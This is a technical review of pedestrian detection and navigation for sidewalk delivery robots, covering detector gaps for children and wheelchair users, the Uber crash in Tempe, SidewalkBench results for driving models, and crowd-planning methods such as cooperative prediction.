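| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |

The most accurate detectors had the largest relative gap between children and adults. Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer children than PRNet did, but it improved much more on adults. One would expect this when developers train and choose models by average error, since children made up only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels. The night-time figures are also imprecise because the night-only set contained just 68 children.

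Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that size explains much of the gap, because children have smaller bounding boxes, which detectors miss more often. A 90 cm toddler looks as tall in an image as a 180 cm adult at twice the distance. If they are right, the gap should shrink for sidewalk robots, which mostly need to detect people nearby. With the camera Liu and colleagues used, a toddler would be about 160 pixels tall at five metres and would fall below 50 pixels only beyond about 16 metres. The figures for cars are therefore poor estimates of how often a sidewalk robot misses a child.

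A pedestrian's posture and any hidden body parts also affect detection. With a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed 22% of pedestrians on average. Hiding a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for an upper-body joint and about 5 for part of the head. Detectors also missed more people who stood with their legs together or were seen from the side rather than from the front or back. The differences for posture and hidden joints were similar when the researchers included only people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size doesn't explain them.

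These results suggest that a stroller approaching the camera makes the parent harder to detect because it hides their legs. But detectors missed people with bent elbows less often, a posture the researchers associate with holding a phone, carrying things or pushing a cart, so pushing a stroller may also make the parent easier to detect. Bent knees also helped detection, but probably few people in this dataset were sitting down, so that finding may not apply to wheelchair users.

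A sidewalk robot's low camera may change which people are hard to detect. A level camera 68 cm above the ground with a 70-degree vertical field of view can see only up to about 1.4 metres on a person one metre away. It would cut off a standing adult's head but could show a toddler or most seated people in full. Training images taken from cars include few adults whose heads are out of frame, so a robot company can't assume that its robots will miss the same people that cars do.

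### A person pushing a bicycle

A vehicle that detects a person can still hit them if its software keeps changing how it classifies them. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a press account of the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings, quoted by Whittaker and colleagues, the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her a vehicle. It then changed the label to "other", vehicle, "other", bicycle, "other" and finally bicycle again.

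The software assigned a different expected path to each label, as Hackaday (2018) noted from the early findings. The board's final report found that the software also stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path when the label changed. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept dropping the earlier positions that would have shown her movement.

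The car's software did not determine that hard braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before impact, when the car was 25 metres away, and Uber had disabled emergency braking. Those figures imply a speed of about 19 m/s. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 7.4 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. At first detection, the car was about 108 metres away and could have stopped with gentle braking of 1.7 m/s².

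More training images of people pushing bicycles might have made the label more stable, but a simpler fix was for the tracker to keep Herzberg's earlier positions when the label changed. Even a basic prediction that she would continue at the same speed would then have put her in the car's path, whether or not the label was correct.

Sidewalk robots meet many people who are pushing or pulling something, including parents with strollers, workers with hand trucks and people pushing someone in a wheelchair. A detector's labels for them can change from frame to frame. PMMA labels a wheelchair and its pusher as one unit and also labels the two people separately, and the best detectors did fairly well on all three labels. Tracking people over time was harder. In one test video with 35 real tracks, combinations of detectors and trackers produced between 407 and 1,543 tracks.

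Tracks average 48 to 162 detections, or about 3 to 11 seconds at 15 images a second, which is usually long enough to measure someone's velocity. But the average can hide many very short tracks. Tracks are most likely to break when people pass close to one another or behind an obstacle, which is also when a robot most needs to predict where they are going.

### The person who travels backwards

A much-repeated story about wheelchair data comes from *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017) by Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. Treviranus describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and propels his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He goes faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and doesn't follow a straight line. Strangers sometimes grab his chair at intersections and push him back onto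 the sidewalk. Treviranus predicts that machines will interpret his movements no better, partly because engineers often remove unusual data as noise, but the article doesn't report a test of this prediction.

Treviranus described the test in an October 2018 blog post. According to Moura, Treviranus showed a driving model images of a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the intersection, where it would have hit her. According to *Disability as an AI Outlier*, a set of study notes from 1Cademy, newer models, trained to recognise people in wheelchairs, would have run her over with "greater confidence". The suggested reason is that these models predicted that every wheelchair user would move forwards.

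The evidence is weak. It is one person's informal test, and the retellings don't identify the model or give the number of trials. Moura calls it anecdotal. The American Foundation for the Blind makes a stronger claim, describing an "experiment" in which a simulated vehicle "consistently collided" with the woman. The Disability Visibility Project (2023) quotes testimony to Congress that repeats the account. All of these versions come from Treviranus, so they don't confirm one another. The explanation that the models predicted forward motion is also a guess.

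The guess is plausible, though, and a small calculation shows how more data could make a prediction worse. Suppose a model has learned that 99% of wheelchair users travel in the direction they face, and that each half-second of tracking a user who is moving backward makes backward travel four times as likely relative to forward travel. The odds start at 99 to 1 against backward travel, so the model needs four half-seconds, or two seconds, to favour it. If more recordings of ordinary wheelchair users raise the 99% to 99.9%, it needs two and a half seconds. A model that couldn't identify the wheelchair would start with even odds and need only half a second.

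In this example, better recognition delays the right prediction. More recordings of people who travel backwards would help, but few may be available. Engineers could also limit the learned expectation so that it doesn't override the motion the sensors measure.

### Children's movements and injuries

Small children are difficult for robots to detect because they are short and move in unusual ways. According to the research blog Failure First, a Knightscope K5 security robot in Palo Alto knocked down a 16-month-old child in July 2016 and ran over the child's foot. The blog attributes this to the robot failing to detect a small child at ground level but offers no sensor data.

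Knightscope gave a different account at the time, saying that the robot had swerved to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it. If that is right, the robot detected the child but predicted the child's movement poorly. The robot would then need to be more cautious around children, whereas a failure to detect the child would require a lower or better sensor. Only the robot's own records could show which repair was needed.

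Prediction models trained mostly on adults probably handle toddlers badly. An adult walking at 1.4 m/s who stops suddenly will be 1.4 metres from the expected position a second later, but a child walking at 1 m/s who turns and runs back at 2 m/s will be 3 metres from it. Children also run towards robots out of curiosity, whereas adults usually walk past. A child who steps out from behind a parent or a parked car may leave the robot no time to build a track.

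The consequences of a collision depend on the robot's mass and speed. MacGregor and Young report in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that 60 kg robots travelling at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries in crash tests. Children were at greater risk because a robot of that size can strike them directly in the head or torso, whereas it is more likely to hit an adult's legs first.

A collision also changes a child's speed more than an adult's because the child weighs less. If a 60 kg robot moving at 11 km/h hits someone who is standing still and the two move off together, the person's speed changes by about 2.5 m/s for a 12 kg toddler and about 1.4 m/s for a 75 kg adult. The toddler can then be injured again by hitting the pavement.

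Many current robots have less kinetic energy than the one in those tests, which had about 280 joules. Starship's robot has 49 joules at full speed, and Avride's has about 170. The test results therefore overstate the danger from Starship's robots at walking pace. They apply better to heavier and faster machines, and MacGregor and Young note that Idaho and Florida already allow speeds up to 16 km/h. At that speed a 60 kg robot would have about 590 joules, twice as much as in the tests. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, because a sharp edge can hurt a child at a speed at which a padded bumper would not.

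### Avoiding things without naming them

A robot doesn't need to identify something to avoid hitting it, which addresses much of this problem. A common method divides the area around the robot into small cells. When a laser pulse or depth camera detects a surface above the ground, the software marks the cell containing it as occupied, and the planner keeps the robot out of that cell. A sofa, an unusual wheelchair and a person pushing a bicycle all occupy cells, however a classifier would label them.

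Detecting obstacles without relying on class labels removes an entire group of failures. It works for objects missing from the training data, doesn't depend on a confidence threshold for the class "person", and would find a stroller that a person-only detector misses. Any robot that relies on class labels alone to decide whether its path is clear has a serious design flaw.

Detection depends on the sensors. A laser that scans at a single height can pass above a wheelchair's footrests or detect only a few thin tubes of its frame, and lasers and cameras can both fail on glass. Von Csefalvay, who uses a wheelchair, describes a serving robot that had some form of obstacle avoidance but kept bumping into the chair while its occupant tried to get out of the way. The account doesn't establish whether the robot's sensors missed the chair or its software kept making it push past.

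Obstacles that can move are harder to handle. The software can track a cluster of occupied cells and assume it will keep moving at the same velocity, which would have been enough in Tempe. But in the grid, a person who is standing still and may step into the robot's path looks much like a post.

A robot that travels at 6 km/h, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1.2 metres to stop in front of a post. Stopping takes about 1.1 seconds, in which a child running at 3 m/s can cover 3.4 metres. To stop before a child running straight towards it arrives, the robot would have to detect the child at least 4.6 metres away. If the robot travelled at 3 km/h, it would still need 2.6 metres.

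A robot that treated every unidentified object as a possible running child would therefore spend most of its time stopped or moving very slowly, because a city sidewalk nearly always has something within 4.6 metres. To make useful progress, the robot has to assume that most objects will stay where they are and most people will keep walking as they were. Class labels make those assumptions more accurate on average, but they also allow the errors that would endanger Treviranus's friend.

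Engineers can limit the harm from wrong labels by using labels only to make the robot more cautious. If the software labels an object as a possible child, the robot slows down earlier. If it labels the object as a wheelchair facing away, the robot still slows down whenever the measured motion shows the chair approaching. This makes the robot brake unnecessarily more often.

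## How learned driving models respond to pedestrians in tests

A robot that has detected a pedestrian still has to drive sensibly around them. The most detailed public test of this is SidewalkBench, a simulator that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles built with Coco Robotics. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) used it to compare nine driving models. The model that was best at following sidewalks hit someone in nearly every run on a crosswalk with pedestrians.

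### How SidewalkBench works

Software generates most of the simulated streets by joining seven types of block, such as straight segments, curves and intersections, into 100 districts of 2 km by 2 km, then adding obstacles and surface textures. Another 11 scenes, each about 150 metres across, are copies of real streets that the team scanned with a lidar and four cameras. The simulated robot is a four-wheeled Coco machine with a top speed of 1.5 m/s.

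All nine models drive using images from a single camera. Five of them (ViNT, NoMaD, MBRA, CityWalker and InternVLA-N1) learned from general navigation data. InternVLA-N1 also takes written instructions and is by far the largest, with 7 billion parameters. The other four learned from recordings of people steering sidewalk robots: MIMIC from 50 hours, S2E from 100, FlowPilot from 300 and OpenPilot from 1,000. OpenPilot began as open-source driver-assistance software for cars, which Liu and colleagues rebuilt and retrained for sidewalks. It is the smallest of the nine, with 8 million parameters.

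The models faced three sets of tests:

- In 330 unit tests, the robot drives 10 to 20 metres along a straight sidewalk, a curve or a crosswalk with no pedestrians. It fails if it hits something, leaves the sidewalk or takes more than 60 seconds.
- In 800 pedestrian tests, simulated people perform one of eight scripted behaviours, with 100 tests for each. The robot's position triggers the behaviour. For example, a pedestrian starts to cross in front of the robot when it is within 4 metres, at a speed that guarantees a collision unless the robot reacts.
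- In 105 long-distance tests, the robot drives more than 100 metres, and about 350 metres on average. After each failure, the simulator puts the robot back on its route and adds one to the count.

### Results by pedestrian behaviour

The table gives the percentage of successful runs for six of the eight behaviours, with an empty straight sidewalk for comparison. Each figure is an average over five repetitions.

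| Model | Sidewalk training | Empty sidewalk | Standing in the way | Head-on | From the side | Overtaking | On a crosswalk | Stop gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | general data | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| NoMaD | general data | 14.4 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| MBRA | general data | 32.4 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| CityWalker | general data | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
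| InternVLA-N1 | general data | 20.0 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| MIMIC | 50 hours | 60.2 | 31.4 | 2.6 | 65.2 | 93.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| S2E | 100 hours | 68.4 | 63.0 | 43.8 | 46.8 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| FlowPilot | 300 hours | 66.8 | 60.2 | 40.6 | 19.8 | 74.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenPilot | 1,000 hours | 81.8 | 83.0 | 16.4 | 34.8 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | – | 38.5 | 32.3 | 17.4 | 19.8 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

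MIMIC succeeded in 93.6% of runs when a pedestrian overtook it and in 2.6% when one approached head-on. A robot being overtaken can usually succeed by driving on as before. MIMIC and OpenPilot did better with an overtaking pedestrian than on an empty sidewalk, so their high overtaking scores are weak evidence that they react well to people.

The head-on pedestrian walks straight at the robot and doesn't step aside, so the robot has to move out of the way. MIMIC collided in 96.6% of these runs. It did much better with people crossing from the side, where braking is often enough. A likely explanation is that MIMIC learned to brake for people but not to move aside for them. Lack of time doesn't explain the difference. The head-on pedestrian starts up to 20 metres away, which leaves about seven seconds at normal walking speed, whereas the robot can cover the 4 metres to a crossing pedestrian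 in under three.

These figures greatly overstate how often the models would hit people on an ordinary street, because most real pedestrians step around a robot. The figures are more relevant to encounters with people who can't or don't step aside, such as a blind pedestrian, someone reading a phone or a wheelchair user with no room to turn.

The effect of adding people is clearest at crosswalks, where the unit tests include the same manoeuvre with and without pedestrians. OpenPilot succeeded in 95.2% of runs on empty crosswalks. With pedestrians present, it never succeeded and hit someone in 99.8% of runs. FlowPilot's success rate fell from 71.8% to 13.6%. In the pedestrian tests, people approach from in front and behind while the robot has to stay within the crosswalk and find the ramp at the far end, which several models had trouble with even when the crosswalk was empty.

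The table omits two behaviours, standing in a group to talk and waiting in a queue. On average, the models succeeded in 17.2% of runs with a group and 12.3% of those with a queue. These rates are low partly because of the scoring rules, under which a robot that passes between two people who are talking fails even if it touches nobody. But the models also hit someone in 38% of the runs with a group and 46% of those with a queue.

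To pass the gesture test, the robot has to stop within 3 metres of a person who is signalling it to stop. CityWalker scored highest, at 11.6%, but in the long-distance tests it also froze about 2.6 times per 100 metres, far more often than any other model, so it may have stopped in front of the person for reasons unrelated to the gesture.

InternVLA-N1 hit only 8.4% of head-on pedestrians, compared with 45.6% for S2E. Liu and colleagues suggest that InternVLA-N1 may understand pedestrians' intentions better than the sidewalk models, but the evidence is thin because it left the sidewalk about once every 10 metres in the long-distance tests, and so often failed before it could reach anyone. ViNT, which could hardly follow a sidewalk, hit only 0.2% of head-on pedestrians.

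### Other benchmarks

Later tests also found large gaps between models and people. In *SONG*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four general navigation models over 500 episodes in a simulator they built with realistic images of 1,000 places and 500 people. They also had five people steer the robot using only its camera image and the direction of the goal. The best model reached the goal in 21.5% of easy episodes and 3% of hard ones, while the human operators reached it in 95.5% and 80%. The models' low scores therefore weren't due to the tests being impossible, although even the operators hit a simulated pedestrian in 18.5% of the hard episodes.

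When Huang and colleagues removed the pedestrians, the best model still succeeded in only 41% of episodes, because the models kept running into walls and furniture.

Success rates from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable because they define success differently. In SidewalkBench, any collision counts as a failure. SONG allows up to four collisions with obstacles but none with people. The outdoor test in *ABot-N1* (2026) allows two collisions of any kind, to allow for small errors in its obstacle maps. *DPed-VLN* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a much larger set of 33,093 episodes with moving pedestrians, in which the robot follows written directions and receives separate scores for efficiency and social safety. Separate scores are more useful here because a robot can reach its goal quickly by forcing people out of its way.

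### From failures per 100 metres to failures per delivery

OpenPilot did best in the long-distance tests, with 0.68 failures per 100 metres in the artificial scenes: 0.32 collisions with people or objects, 0.24 departures from the sidewalk and 0.12 freezes. At that rate, a 2 km delivery would have about 13.6 failures, or one every two minutes at the model's average speed of 1.19 m/s.

If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of completing a stretch without a failure is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the expected number of failures. For 100 metres, m is 0.68 and the chance is about 51%. For 2 km, m is 13.6 and the chance is about one in a million. For 99% of 2 km trips to be free of failures, m would have to fall to about 0.01, or one failure every 200 km, which is about 1,350 times lower than the rate used here.

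The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose half of all routes are easy, with 0.1 failures per 100 metres, and the other half are hard, with 1.26. The average is still 0.68, and the average delivery still has 13.6 failures. But a 2 km trip on an easy route has a 13.5% chance of having no failures, so about 7% of all trips would have none. Real failures probably cluster around crowded or badly built places. Operators can therefore gain a lot by choosing their routes, though customers on hard streets would still get poor service.

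The simulated robot also had no detailed map, automatic brake or remote operator, all of which commercial robots may have. The tests withheld the true destination, and models that need a goal point received a random one a few metres ahead, so that none could succeed just by heading for the goal. In one respect the tests were too easy, because the simulator waited for each model to finish computing before it moved the pedestrians. The failure rate is therefore not an estimate for Coco's or any other company's fleet, but it indicates how many failures the map, brake and operator would have to prevent if a robot's model were no better than those tested.

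### How much more training data helps

Liu and colleagues retrained OpenPilot on different amounts of sidewalk driving to separate the effect of data from that of the model's design.

| Hours of sidewalk recordings | Average share of route completed in unit tests | Failures per 100 m in long-distance tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.7% | 7.57 |
| 100 | 81.9% | 2.59 |
| 300 | 84.8% | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 91.1% | 0.68 |

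Increasing the data 100-fold cut the failure rate by a factor of 11. If this trend continued, reducing failures by a further factor of 1,350 would take about a billion hours of recordings. A fleet of 2,000 robots, each recording ten hours of human driving a day, would need about 137 years to collect that much. But the improvement from 300 to 1,000 hours was steeper than average, and extrapolating from that step alone gives about 7 million hours, which the same fleet could record in about a year. Four data points are too few to show which estimate is closer, and neither trend is likely to hold over such a range.

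The kind of training data also mattered. ViNT had 25.24 failures per 100 metres after training on general data and 1.24 after retraining on 300 hours of sidewalk driving. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount and type of data matter more than the model's design. Their results suggest training methods also make a large difference. MIMIC, trained on only 50 hours of data, had 1.41 failures per 100 metres, fewer than OpenPilot trained on 300 hours. MIMIC's artificial recovery examples may have helped, as may its low average speed of 0.61 m/s.

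Models trained on more hours of driving did not consistently do better with pedestrians. Among the four sidewalk models, the success rate with head-on pedestrians was 2.6% for the model trained on 50 hours, 43.8% for 100 hours, 40.6% for 300 hours and 16.4% for 1,000 hours. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of driving time, because the models also differ in design and the retraining experiment did not include the pedestrian tests. But 1,000 hours were not enough to teach OpenPilot to cross a road among people, which would be expected if typical driving contains few encounters in which the robot has to give way.

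### Trials on real sidewalks

Real-world trials avoid the artificial behaviour of simulated pedestrians, but they are small. He, Ma and colleagues compared MIMIC with CityWalker on four routes of 20, 20, 50 and 400 metres. MIMIC reached 90% of its goals, CityWalker retrained on the same recordings reached 70%, and the original CityWalker reached 55%. On the 400-metre route, a person had to intervene four times with MIMIC, 11 times with the retrained CityWalker and 19 times with the original.

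MIMIC's success rate of 76% with crossing pedestrians probably comes from about 17 crossings. That is the smallest number that could produce the reported percentages for all three models, and it is close to the 16 crossings that would result from two on each of the four routes, by day and by night. With 13 successes in 17, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 90%. The trial supports the claim that MIMIC was better than CityWalker, but it can't show whether MIMIC would fail with one pedestrian in ten or nearly half.

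He and colleagues tested FlowPilot on 16 routes totalling about 2.8 km. People had to drive 2.0% of the distance (about 56 metres) before the model learned from human takeovers, and 1.2% (about 34 metres) afterwards. Interventions per kilometre fell by 52%. In ten further trials at dusk and at night, covering about 17.8 km, the retrained version again needed less help. The team did not repeat the comparison with older models on these longer routes because some of those models drove too erratically to be safe.

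In one reported failure, FlowPilot met pedestrians and other robots in a narrow passage and kept stopping until someone intervened. In another, it stopped at a crosswalk because a pedestrian remained nearby, and never tried edging forward or changing position. A collision rate would count both encounters as safe, even though the robot was blocking the passage in the first.

*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system for a robot with wheeled legs. It also works without a prepared map but divides the driving among three models. A large vision-language model on a remote server reads walking directions from a web map and chooses the next instruction, such as "cross the road to the left". A smaller model on the robot draws a path in the camera image. A third, trained in simulation, follows that path and uses depth images to avoid obstacles. The first two take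 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to respond, so avoiding a pedestrian who steps out depends mainly on the third, which updates five times a second.

The robot completed three trips of up to 426 metres through a busy city centre without help. Another trip, 1.37 km along rural trails and across a campus, needed two short interventions. At that trip's intervention rate, a 2 km delivery would need about three interventions on average, and about 5% of deliveries would need none. That is far better than OpenPilot's result in simulation, but the estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two interventions, and rural trails have fewer pedestrians than city sidewalks.

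### Learning from fleet logs and corrections

The cheapest way for companies to give a model more training on rare encounters is to search the recordings they already have. A thousand hours of video at 20 frames a second contains 72 million frames, so software has to do most of the searching. It can look for hard braking, operator takeovers, or moments when the model's planned path differs greatly from the one a human driver took. Engineers then check the clips, label them and give them more weight in training.

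Searching logs for braking or operator interventions can miss the most dangerous encounters. If a robot fails to notice a child and rolls past a few centimetres away, it doesn't brake, and if the operator doesn't react either, nothing in the log flags the encounter. A separate detector that doesn't have to run in real time could find some of these cases in the stored video, but it might miss the same pedestrians the robot did.

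Retraining a driving model on operators' takeovers can make it perform worse. He et al. compared several methods in simulation, where FlowPilot initially succeeded in 42% of runs over 20 metres with obstacles. Retraining with HG-DAgger, in which a human decides when to take over, reduced this to 31%. Simply imitating the corrections reduced it to 22%, even with several times as much data. Training on a small set of unusual situations probably overwrote some of what the model had learned about ordinary driving.

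FlowPilot's own method, which also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, raised success to 55%. Without that penalty, success was 29%. Collisions fell from 43% to 31% of runs, but the share of runs in which the robot left the sidewalk rose from 1% to 14%.

### Staging rare encounters in simulation

When engineers lack recordings of an encounter with pedestrians, they can simulate it. Liu and colleagues did this for the two pedestrian behaviours FlowPilot performed worst, handling crosswalks and responding to stop gestures. A planning program drove a simulated robot through these situations, using the pedestrians' exact positions to avoid collisions, until the team had 500 successful examples of each behaviour. The team then used the examples to retrain the parts of FlowPilot that choose a path, leaving the part that processes images unchanged.

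| Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk with pedestrians, simulated | 13.6% | 69% |
| Crosswalk with pedestrians, real | 0% | 40% |
| Stop gesture, simulated | 0% | 49% |
| Stop gesture, real | 0% | 50% |

These are large gains from a small amount of artificial data, and they carried over to a real robot. But the real-robot figures come from ten trials for each behaviour at two locations, with four and five successes. If the retraining had made no difference, a gap at least as large as zero versus four successes in ten would occur about 9% of the time, and zero versus five about 3%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Liu and colleagues call for more validation.

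The simulated tests after retraining used the same scripts as the training examples, so they show that FlowPilot learned the two behaviours in those scripts, but not that it handles pedestrians better in general. The tests didn't cover the other six behaviours, so it is unclear whether the model now stops for people who are only waving to a friend.

Broader training in simulation has helped less so far. Huang and colleagues retrained a model called NavDP on about 2,000 simulated trips, then tested it on a real robot with people walking towards it. With one person, the robot succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, up from 2 before retraining. With two people, it succeeded in 2 of 20, up from 1. Staging specific encounters that a model is known to fail may be more effective than adding general practice, but engineers would still have to work out which encounters to stage.

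Adversarial testing automates part of that search. A program varies a simulated pedestrian's starting point, speed and timing, keeps the variations that make the robot fail, and varies those further. Engineers then train the robot on the failures and repeat the process. SidewalkBench includes a simple hand-written version, a pedestrian who times a crossing to cause a collision. An unrestricted search tends to produce pedestrians who sprint into the robot from behind a wall, which no robot could avoid, so engineers have to limit it to plausible movements. The program also can't find failures that involve anything its designers didn't include, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

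### Reinforcement learning from recorded crowds

Reinforcement learning in simulation needs realistic pedestrians. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took them from videos people filmed while walking through cities. Software turned each 20-second clip into a map of walkable ground and a set of moving points, one for each pedestrian. A simulated robot could then choose its own route while the pedestrians repeated their recorded movements.

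After training on 33.8 hours of video, the policy succeeded in 92.6% of 2,155 clips from cities that were not in its training data, and hit a pedestrian in 3.7%. In a shorter comparison, reinforcement learning had a success rate of 91.4%, compared with 55.3% for copying the movements of the person filming. Compounding error probably explains much of the gap. The policy also hit pedestrians less often when trained on more video, in 13.5% of clips with a quarter of the videos, 5.0% with half and 4.4% with all of them.

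When Wang and colleagues penalised a robot for coming within 1.2 metres of anyone, its collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5%. The robot may have learned to make detours that led it into other people, so rewarding distance does not reliably make a robot behave considerately.

The recorded pedestrians can't react to the robot, so it could have learned bad habits in training. To check this, Wang and colleagues tested the policy in Arena, a separate simulator whose pedestrians do react. The policy succeeded in 81.2% of runs, compared with 75.0% for the best of three existing methods. On a real four-legged robot, it succeeded in 19 of 20 short trials with scripted encounters, while a conventional planner succeeded in eight.

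These scores are much higher than those on SidewalkBench, partly because the task was easier. In the Arena comparison, every method received the pedestrians' exact positions and did not have to find them in camera images. In the video tests, the robot started on the path of the person filming, whom the other pedestrians had already walked around. Many of them would therefore have left room for the robot, whereas the pedestrian in SidewalkBench approached it head-on.

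The remaining failures were concentrated in a few places. One shopping street in Zurich with trams and cyclists accounted for 27 of the 159 failures, about three times the average per video across the 19 test videos. The simulator treats everything except pedestrians as stationary, so the policy could not learn how trams or bicycles move.

### World models

A world model learns to predict how a scene will change, which gives a robot another way to learn from video without steering data. In *DR-VLA*, Tian, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained one on 10,000 hours of first-person internet video. They argue that recordings from legged robots, which total 5 to 15 hours even in the largest public sets, are too few to cover the long tail. Their model predicts what kinds of objects will be present in the next moments, how far away they will be and how they will relate to one another. It leaves out colour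 and lighting, which makes it easier to apply what the model learns from a camera at head height to a robot near the ground.

The team then used 2,000 clips, about 17 hours of video, from delivery robots that people drove remotely to teach the model to steer. On clips held back from training, it scored about 5% better than the best competing model on a combined measure of safety, comfort, progress and obedience to instructions, a modest gain for so much video. The test compared planned paths with recorded scenes instead of letting the robot drive, so it doesn't show whether the model would have avoided more people.

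A world model could still help a robot anticipate what people will do. People in its training videos yield, go around groups and wait for others to pass, and the model has to learn these patterns to predict what the camera will show next. But it sorts objects into a fixed list of categories, such as pedestrians and vehicles. If the list has no entry for a stroller, its description of the scene will include at most the object's presence and distance.

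### Who is missing from the simulations

None of SidewalkBench's eight scripted behaviours involves a wheelchair user, a stroller or a child. Its pedestrians are animated human bodies that walk, stand, queue or gesture. The simulator detects collisions by treating each pedestrian as an upright cylinder with a radius of 30 cm. If engineers gave a simulated parent a stroller without changing that cylinder, a robot could drive through the stroller and the test would record a success.

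Wang and colleagues' videos probably include some children and wheelchair users, since they show real streets. But the simulator represents each detected person only as a disc of 25 cm radius with a position and a velocity. This preserves the timing of a child's sudden turn but not the length of a wheelchair. Anyone the detector missed is absent from the simulation, so the groups that detectors miss most often are likely to be underrepresented in training.

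At least one simulator for sidewalk robots includes children. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) simulates adults, children and cyclists who can't see the robot, because people often overlook small robots. The three groups differ in size and speed, but all follow the same rule for avoiding one another smoothly, so a simulated child never runs up to the robot or turns back towards a parent. More realistic simulation would require recordings of how children and wheelchair users move around robots, and those encounters are rare in the fleets' own data.

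## Giving way on narrow sidewalks and curb ramps

Most encounters between a robot and a pedestrian end well regardless of how the robot behaves, because the person steps aside. Encounters are difficult when the person can't move over, or when the person and the robot both move to the same side.

### How two people pass each other

Two people walking towards each other rarely speak. Each watches the other's path and drifts slightly to one side, which shows the other where to go. When few people are around, usually only one moves. Occasionally both step to the same side, notice the mistake and step back together.

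Siebinga (2024), in *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*, simulated the awkward sidestepping that can happen when two pedestrians meet head-on. The pedestrians start 15 metres apart on a sidewalk 2.5 metres wide and walk towards each other at 1.3 m/s. Each has a plan for the next seven seconds and a belief about where the other will go. Each assigns a probability of one half to the other keeping the same heading, and divides the remaining half between passing on the left and passing on the right, depending on where the other person is and whether they have started to sidestep.

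The model uses each pedestrian's plan and belief about the other to calculate the risk that the two will come within 30 cm of each other. A pedestrian makes a new plan when this risk exceeds their personal limit. Each takes about half a second to notice a change in the other's movement, so both can switch sides before either sees the other doing it.

Siebinga ran five scenarios 100 times each and counted a dance whenever both pedestrians chose a side and then changed to the other.

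| Scenario | Dances in 100 runs | Collisions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both start in the middle with the same risk limit | 6 | 2 |
| They start 20 cm out of line | 0 | 0 |
| They have different risk limits | 0 | 0 |
| Both expect people to keep to the right | 3 | 0 |
| One expects people to keep right, the other left | 26 | 25 |

Opposed expectations clearly cause trouble in the model. The benefit of shared expectations is less certain, because the drop from six dances to three could easily be chance. Siebinga also couldn't check the model against real encounters, since researchers have rarely recorded the dance. Real people would avoid many of the collisions by speaking or gesturing. A robot has fewer ways to avoid them, and the models in SidewalkBench almost never obeyed a gesture.

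The results suggest that a robot should move to one side early and stay there, which gives the other person a clearer signal than changing sides whenever its prediction changes. In the model, an offset of only 20 cm ended the side-to-side dances. This precaution only works where the sidewalk is wide enough for the robot and the person to pass each other.

### Why a cautious planner freezes

A typical planner draws a margin for error around each pedestrian's predicted positions and searches for a route outside the margins. The robot slows down or steers around the pedestrians if the planner finds a route, and stops if it doesn't. The margins grow the further ahead the planner predicts, and they merge in a crowd.

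*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres even though a usable path normally exists.

Suppose a planner rejects any path with more than a 5% chance of contact, and each person nearby has a 2% chance of stepping into whichever path the robot takes. With two people, the total risk is about 4% and the robot drives on. With three, it is 5.9% and the robot stops, even though each person's chance of stepping into its path is still 2%.

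Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that better prediction alone isn't enough to get a robot through a crowd. Even given every person's exact path, a planner can freeze or take a long detour when people walk shoulder to shoulder, because those paths leave no gap. The people might well have parted to let the robot through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that tried to make way for everyone hit a wall.

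Trautman's alternative predicts the paths of the people and the robot together. The model starts with separate probability distributions for each person's path and the robot's. It then multiplies them by a factor of 1 − α·exp(−d/2h²) for every pair at every moment, where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model enforces that margin. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they touch, so combinations of paths with near collisions become improbable. The likely combinations include some in which people make room. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, then recalculates.

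In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues compared a cooperative planner with alternatives in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with 488 completed runs across a six-metre stretch of floor. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation factor behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

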